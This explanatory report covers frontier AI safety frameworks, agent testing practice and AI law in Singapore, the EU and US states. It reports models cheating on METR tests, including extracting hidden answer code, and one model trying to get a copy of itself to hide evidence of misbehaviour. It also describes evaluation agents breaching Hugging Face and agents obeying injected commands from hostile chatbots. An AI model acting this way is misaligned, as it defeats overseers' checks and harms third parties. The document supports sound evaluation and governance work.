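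At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that estimates the risk left after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. The company can release a new model between reports, with its own system card. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were right.

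### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public between June and August. On the new version, Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

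Experts then tried Astra on tougher targets. It built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is alarming, but it doesn't obviously meet the definition. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published evidence covers a browser engine, one browser and one operating system. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI claims in its summary only that nobody has to guide each step. A complete attack on a hardened target from a general goal would have been enough by itself to meet the threshold, but the company gave no separate evidence of one. OpenAI probably decided that waiting for a perfect match would be foolish. It was right to err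 in that direction, but this means the designation was a judgement rather than a measurement.

The Critical level calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, until it had set stricter security requirements. The largest run restarted on 28 August. A company can only measure a capability once the model has it, so much of the development that needed protecting had already taken place by the time anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

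Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to deal with hostile users and with unauthorised actions by the model itself. To counter hostile users, it trained Astra to refuse more often and applied stricter rules to accounts that looked risky. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it. One test tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

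OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and that it could release Astra while at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. When a monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get to review it. A task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead, so a deployer who builds an agent on Astra has to plan for interruptions.

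How much protection is "sufficient" remains unclear. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the 2025 version for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, and concluded that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". In Astra's case, OpenAI's account does not show whether a refusal rate of 80% would have delayed the release, or whether 91.5% was just the best OpenAI could do by September.

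### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Also in September 2026, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel ones.

A model can reach CB-1 without reaching CB-2 because the thresholds concern different people. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological agent. It hasn't reached CB-2 if a well-funded team trying to design a new agent would still have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic measures a model's help against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can still reach a threshold even if its recent predecessors were nearly as helpful.

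Under the policy, a model at CB-1 must have protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend those protections to more kinds of use, so that they covered the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It would also have had to identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

That is a smaller jump than the gap between the two dangers suggests. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry make its models hard for even well-resourced attackers to jailbreak or steal, which would probably take security close to RAND's Level 4, but it doesn't promise to reach that level itself. So the CB-2 verdict is an important warning to the world, but it constrains Anthropic rather less.

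Anthropic has since improved one of the relevant safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in the company's programme that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic judged the result itself, comparing the system with rewards programmes it had run from April to September.

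### When does AI research count as automated?

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic still had a separate, lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for entry-level research, although its threshold for misaligned AI addresses much the same concern about sabotage.

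A model now crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

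Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and uses it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate, because twice the work rarely produces twice the progress.

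METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high, but even a much smaller productivity gain would be far out of proportion to the faster rise in scores.

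The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its interval extends well above that. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. But METR compared the past year with Anthropic's earlier average. The policy also requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress, which would probably give a lower figure.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors no current model had crossed that threshold, but that it might soon be crossed, and that the company was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always noticed such accelerations promptly. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, but it is an AI-written Swedish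 summary of a Financial Times report and is too indirect to rely on.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a steady or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement. But a developer that rewrites its own threshold as its models get close invites suspicion, and an outside body would be better placed to make such changes. If Anthropic crosses the threshold, the model becomes "highly capable" under the policy, and the company's remaining promises to delay development can take effect.

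### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026 those promises were much broader. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The pledge didn't depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and those it recommends for the whole industry.

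Anthropic describes pausing development as a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances. The one that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

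Three narrower commitments remain:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety.
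- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These leave out the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay in that case, or if it didn't know how far ahead it was. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

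The argument for the change is strongest if a pause by Anthropic would have no effect on anyone else. But every leading developer can make the same argument. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two companies with such clauses can each cite the other as a reason not to stop. An unconditional pledge at least gave a rival some reason to believe that it wouldn't be the only one to pause.

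If Anthropic believes that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the new policy requires it to explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the Risk Report. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress on them. Some of the goals are easier to meet than they sound. In April, for example, Anthropic reported that it had achieved its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which didn't require finishing them.

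The obvious objection to relying on a company's judgement is commercial pressure, which has grown since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said that concern for the share price might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees could unite to neutralise the Trust in a dispute over postponing a release. Criticism has also come from inside. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, accused both Anthropic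 and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was criticising their safety practices in general, not this particular change.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and under the current text, it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where nothing requires one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues instead for slowing down, with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

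On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further, promising that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This closely resembles the old pledge, but he made it in a speech at a stock exchange, and version 3.4 of the policy contains no such commitment. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, so a firmer promise may follow.

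### OpenAI's promised rewrite

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have published the new version by December, which would leave the April 2025 text in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, said that the breach and early evidence about Astra had made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training.

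In May 2026, before the breach, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements. This document is separate from the rewrite and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Two improvements would have helped with Astra. OpenAI could specify how strong the evidence for a safeguard must be before release, and it could require tests at set points during training so that a model doesn't reach the Critical level unnoticed. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk from training to deployment suggests that it is moving towards such tests in practice. A published rule would let outsiders check whether OpenAI carries them out.

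### What independent reviewers have found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies to identify shared features, but doesn't grade them. METR isn't completely impartial, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which dates from before the pledge was removed.

The review of Google DeepMind's framework is more recent and more critical. It describes version 3.1 as an improvement overall, mainly because of the higher security standard and a new set of capability levels. But it criticizes the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The new version also merges the risks of misalignment and automated AI research into one category. That makes sense for agents that do research inside the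 company, where a model with the wrong aims could do the most damage.

The commentary on OpenAI's framework responds to the 2025 revision. It welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version had barely mentioned, and finds the new structure more sensible. However, it calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate" and is moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattack. It was written well before OpenAI had to apply those thresholds to Astra.

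## How are agents tested under each kind of framework?

A deployer tests its whole agentic system, with the tools, permissions and controls it will have in use, to see whether it does its job without causing harm. A developer or government safety institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities by trying to find the most it can do. The tester may turn safeguards off, because a determined attacker might get past them or steal the model.

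A good result on one kind of test does little to predict the result on the other. If the travel assistant books 200 practice trips correctly, its owner learns that it can book trips, but not whether its model could break into the airline's computers, because no practice trip required that. Even if the developer finds that the model can't break into anything, the assistant may still make a mistake such as booking the weekend of the wedding.

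| | Deployer's test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole system, with its controls on | The model, with whatever tools and prompts bring out its best |
| Bad news | The agent fails at its task or breaks a rule | The model succeeds at something dangerous |
| How a poor test misleads | The tasks are too easy, so the system looks more reliable than it is | The model gets too few attempts or too little computing power, so it looks weaker than it is |

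### What IMDA tells deployers to test

IMDA advises organisations to test four things before they release an agent:

- Task execution: does the agent complete the whole task accurately?
- Policy compliance: does it follow procedures and ask for human approval when it should?
- Tool use: does it call the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs?
- Robustness: does it cope with errors and unusual cases?

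For the travel assistant, a robustness test might make the airline's website time out just after taking the payment, to check that the agent doesn't pay again.

Testers should examine every step, including the agent's reasoning, as well as the result. For example, an assistant planning a trip to a wedding could produce a correct itinerary even if it had searched the user's private messages for a date that was already in her calendar. Organisations with several agents should test them separately and then together, partly to see what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one. The test environment should closely resemble the real one, but giving an untested agent real tools is dangerous.

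Agents don't always act the same way twice, so IMDA recommends repeating tests, with small variations, to catch rare but serious failures. It doesn't specify how many runs are enough. As a statistical rule of thumb, an agent that passes *n* independent runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. Few deployers will run that many before each release, so if a single failure would be disastrous, a firm limit on the payment tool is better protection than any number of tests they could realistically run.

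IMDA suggests scoring these runs with fixed software checks for tool calls, which have a definite format, and with people or another AI model for the agent's reasoning. In January 2026 MDDI said that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents, which would build on its existing starter kit for testing language-model applications. IMDA announced a separate kit for agentic systems in October.

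One of IMDA's case studies describes a narrow but useful test. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, worried that its internal agent might give employees information they weren't authorised to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and worked gradually towards forbidden topics, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those an authorised user received, to see whether anything had leaked. They also showed the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions, to see whether it would correct them. Other deployers could copy this design, because comparing answers with an authorised account's makes the scoring less subjective.

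### The trial by Google and Singapore

In August 2025 Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA began a roughly four-month trial of computer use agents on government work. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the three uses they chose: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance.

For the website checks, the testers planted faults, including inactive pages and filler text, and the agent identified them correctly. Planting faults is a good method because the testers know the right answers in advance.

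In the chatbot tests, the agent had to send other chatbots a varied set of prompts based on real jailbreaks and record their replies. It handled different languages and formats well, and it was also tested on recovering from slow pages and usage limits. But it read the screen through screenshots and struggled to copy long replies accurately. CSA concludes that agents can "reliably perform large-scale safety testing", though it concedes that the approach can produce errors. "Reliably" is too strong, because a harmful sentence may appear in a long reply that the agent copies inaccurately.

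The most useful result came from the social assistance test, in which testers gave the agent irrelevant personal details to see whether it would leave them out of the application. In a significant number of cases, it included them. According to its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have counted those cases as successes.

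The team also tried prompt injection. Because the safety-testing agent has to talk to other organisations' chatbots, an attacker could build one that puts malicious commands in its replies. The agent sometimes obeyed such commands and went to arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would prevent this. IMDA's case study gives no rates for these failures, so deployers can use it to learn what to look for but not to estimate how often it will happen.

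### What the safety institutes learned about testing agents

The safety institutes and similar offices of eight countries, along with the European Commission's AI Office, ran a joint exercise in testing agents that showed how easily such tests go wrong.

The eight countries were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the exercise's publication to July 2025. The models are therefore old, and the lessons about method matter more than the scores.

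Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. The tasks put the agents in three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses outright.
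- The user asks for something harmless, but the agent reads a hidden command along the way. It passes if the command fails and it doesn't refuse the user's task.
- The user's harmless request contains a trap, such as a file of tweets to post, one of which includes a password. The agent passes if it avoids the harm or asks for clarification.

The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The drop is alarming, but these rates mix safety with competence. An agent failed the third situation if it couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in some such failure. Conversely, some agents passed the injection test only because they copied the hidden command as ordinary text without treating it as an instruction. A deployer should score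 competence and safety separately to know which one to fix.

Unrealistic tools also caused problems. A simulated search tool for GitHub didn't accept GitHub's usual search terms, so agents that used them made no progress. Other agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for a Social Security application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is unclear from that test whether the agent would have refused a real request.

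The institutes also tried two models as judges. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the models' judgments differed from those of human assessors about 23% and 28% of the time. In one case the models classed a transfer of money from stolen accounts as benign. Their judgments were usually more lenient than people's, though stricter in Mandarin. This is a problem for deployers who follow IMDA's suggestion to use models to score long records. People should check a sample of the results, including the passes.

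Another part of the exercise, led by AISI, tested two open models on hacking tasks. The agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability. Raising the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit, and its own tests in 2026 found that they did.

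### A simulated attack on a company

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The testers tell the model to attack and give it access to the network, neither of which a responsible deployer would do with an everyday agent such as a travel assistant.

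In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

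AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two versions of Mythos Preview more than a third of the time, even if they were equally good. AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

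These results could understate or overstate the models' abilities. The models would probably score higher with a larger token limit. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so a real company might be much harder to attack. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

For a deployer, such a result is a good reason to keep any agent built on this model off a weakly defended office network.

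### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks in research and software engineering. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR has the model attempt the tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%, called the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything people do in that time.

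The method needs some tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks remain for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its updated set of tasks as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. AISI has the same problem with its time horizons for hacking. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

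The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Cheating created a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

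| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

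Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work, but less sense when testing for dangerous capabilities, which include finding and exploiting weaknesses. For a deployer, the cheating matters more than the time horizon, because an agent that looks for loopholes in a test may also look for them in a gym's booking system. METR warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so each deployer would have to measure the rate of cheating in its own system.

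A later model that appeared to cheat less wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it could have learned to hide its cheating. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says outsiders can't rule out hidden cheating without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

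METR got more of that access in its 11-week study of Anthropic, which included staff interviews and results from unreleased models. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with a public test.

### From test tasks to real work

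METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely limit resources. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The benchmark is still useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a time horizon will hold for its own work.

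Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from data OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 that their models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from differences in the expertise of the people whose times are used. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied at OpenAI, the remaining gap would be about threefold. That is still large, especially since Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

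### Reliability over many steps

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the 50% success rate used in METR's graph is far too low for most deployers. A model's time horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

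Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20), so nearly one task in five goes wrong.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

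Independence means that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at another. Steps often aren't independent, because failures can share a cause. For example, the travel assistant might misread one date format, which appears in one request out of 100. If that request fails at all 20 steps and the other 99 succeed at every step, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. If instead no two failures occur in the same task, each of the 20 steps fails in a different 1% of tasks, so 20% of tasks fail. With 99% success at each step, the success rate for the whole task can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

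It can be even lower if the 99% comes from testing each step separately. A test of the hotel search alone supplies the correct dates, but in real use the assistant reads the dates from the calendar and may get them wrong. This is a good reason to follow IMDA's advice to test the entire workflow.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If a check catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the failure rate at each step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time. But the check has to catch errors the agent missed, and a second copy of the same model may miss the same ones.

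Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons suggest that its errors weren't independent. If it had made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% time horizon would have been about a third of its 50% time horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. It was actually 27 minutes. The estimates are noisy, but the most likely explanation is that some short tasks were much harder for the model than their length suggests. A deployer should find out which of its own tasks are like that, because an average success rate won't show which ones they are.

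The average is even less useful when attackers can keep trying. If each version of a hidden command has an independent 1% chance of fooling the travel assistant, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance that at least one will work. The attacker can then use that version against every other customer with the same assistant.

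## What does the law require, and who checks?

Deployers mostly decide for themselves how much of this testing to do. Singapore has no legislation specific to AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, so an organisation does not break the law just by ignoring the Model Framework. Developers of the most capable models have less freedom, because the European Union and three American states have begun to turn parts of these developers' safety frameworks into legal duties. The EU can also inspect the models.

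### What legal accountability means in Singapore

Organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). The general rule is that people and companies answer for their actions whether or not they used AI. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists data protection, consumer protection and intellectual property law among its examples. In July, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that employers who use AI tools must still follow the fair employment rules in the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. An employer can't excuse the unfair screening of applicants by saying that its agent made the choice.

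Private claims are more complicated. If a hotel's booking agent cancels a family's rooms by mistake, the family can claim under its contract with the hotel, and the hotel may be able to recover the money from the agent's vendor if the contract between them allows it. If the same agent floods a nearby restaurant's reservation system with requests and takes it offline for an evening, the restaurant would probably have to sue for negligence, because it has no contract with anyone involved. It would need to show that the hotel owed it a duty of care, that the hotel breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that wasn't too remote.

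Between March and May 2026, IMDA asked more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community to consider such problems. Most thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Proving a case would be much harder. The restaurant may be unable to get the agent's logs or pay an expert to interpret them, and the hotel, the vendor and the model's developer can all blame one another. The restaurant can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person. It also can't rely on Singapore's product liability law, which doesn't cover losses from AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*.

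The group had no answer for cases where everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something unforeseeable, and the discussion paper recommends neither negligence nor strict liability for them. Under negligence law, the victim might be left with the loss because nobody was at fault. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, would spare the victim a long dispute about blame, but it could expose companies to liability with no clear limit and give others less reason to be careful.

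The Model Framework could still matter in court. Judges often look at published guidance when they decide what reasonable care required, so a hotel that had ignored IMDA's advice on rate limits might have trouble defending itself against the restaurant. Following the advice wouldn't guarantee that the hotel would win. A customer can also make the framework binding on a vendor by writing it into their contract.

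It isn't clear when the government would make any of this compulsory. In May, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger. In July, the ministry told another MP that the need for regulation depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. These criteria are sensible, but they give a hospital or bank little idea of what to prepare for.

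### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that may pose "systemic risks". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP (calculations during training). According to the European Commission, the provider (the company that develops the model) must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act also requires the provider to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

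The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter asks for something very like a developer's safety framework, except that a regulator gets to read it. A company that signs must:

- write a framework that defines levels of risk, the safeguards for each level and who in the company is responsible
- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time of its release
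- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm
- publish summaries of its framework and reports where the public needs them to understand or reduce the risks

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This partly fills gaps in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed. Both must assess manipulation, although neither has a threshold for it. Anthropic must also assess cyberattacks, another gap in its framework.

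Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed too. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta hadn't signed. Meta must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can arrange independent evaluations with access to source code.

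It is less clear how firmly the AI Office will use these powers. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Commission intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That may fix problems faster than litigation would, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the dialogue is changing anything.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million.

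These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model and protect whistleblowers. ZwillGen (2025) notes that they must report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. Under the California Legislature's bill text, they send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

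The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most failures of deployed agents are far less severe. But one type of incident that developers must report is relevant to agents at any company. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

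SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own safety framework. It doesn't say how safe a model must be, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days. Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, when the law was already in force, by dropping its pledge to pause.

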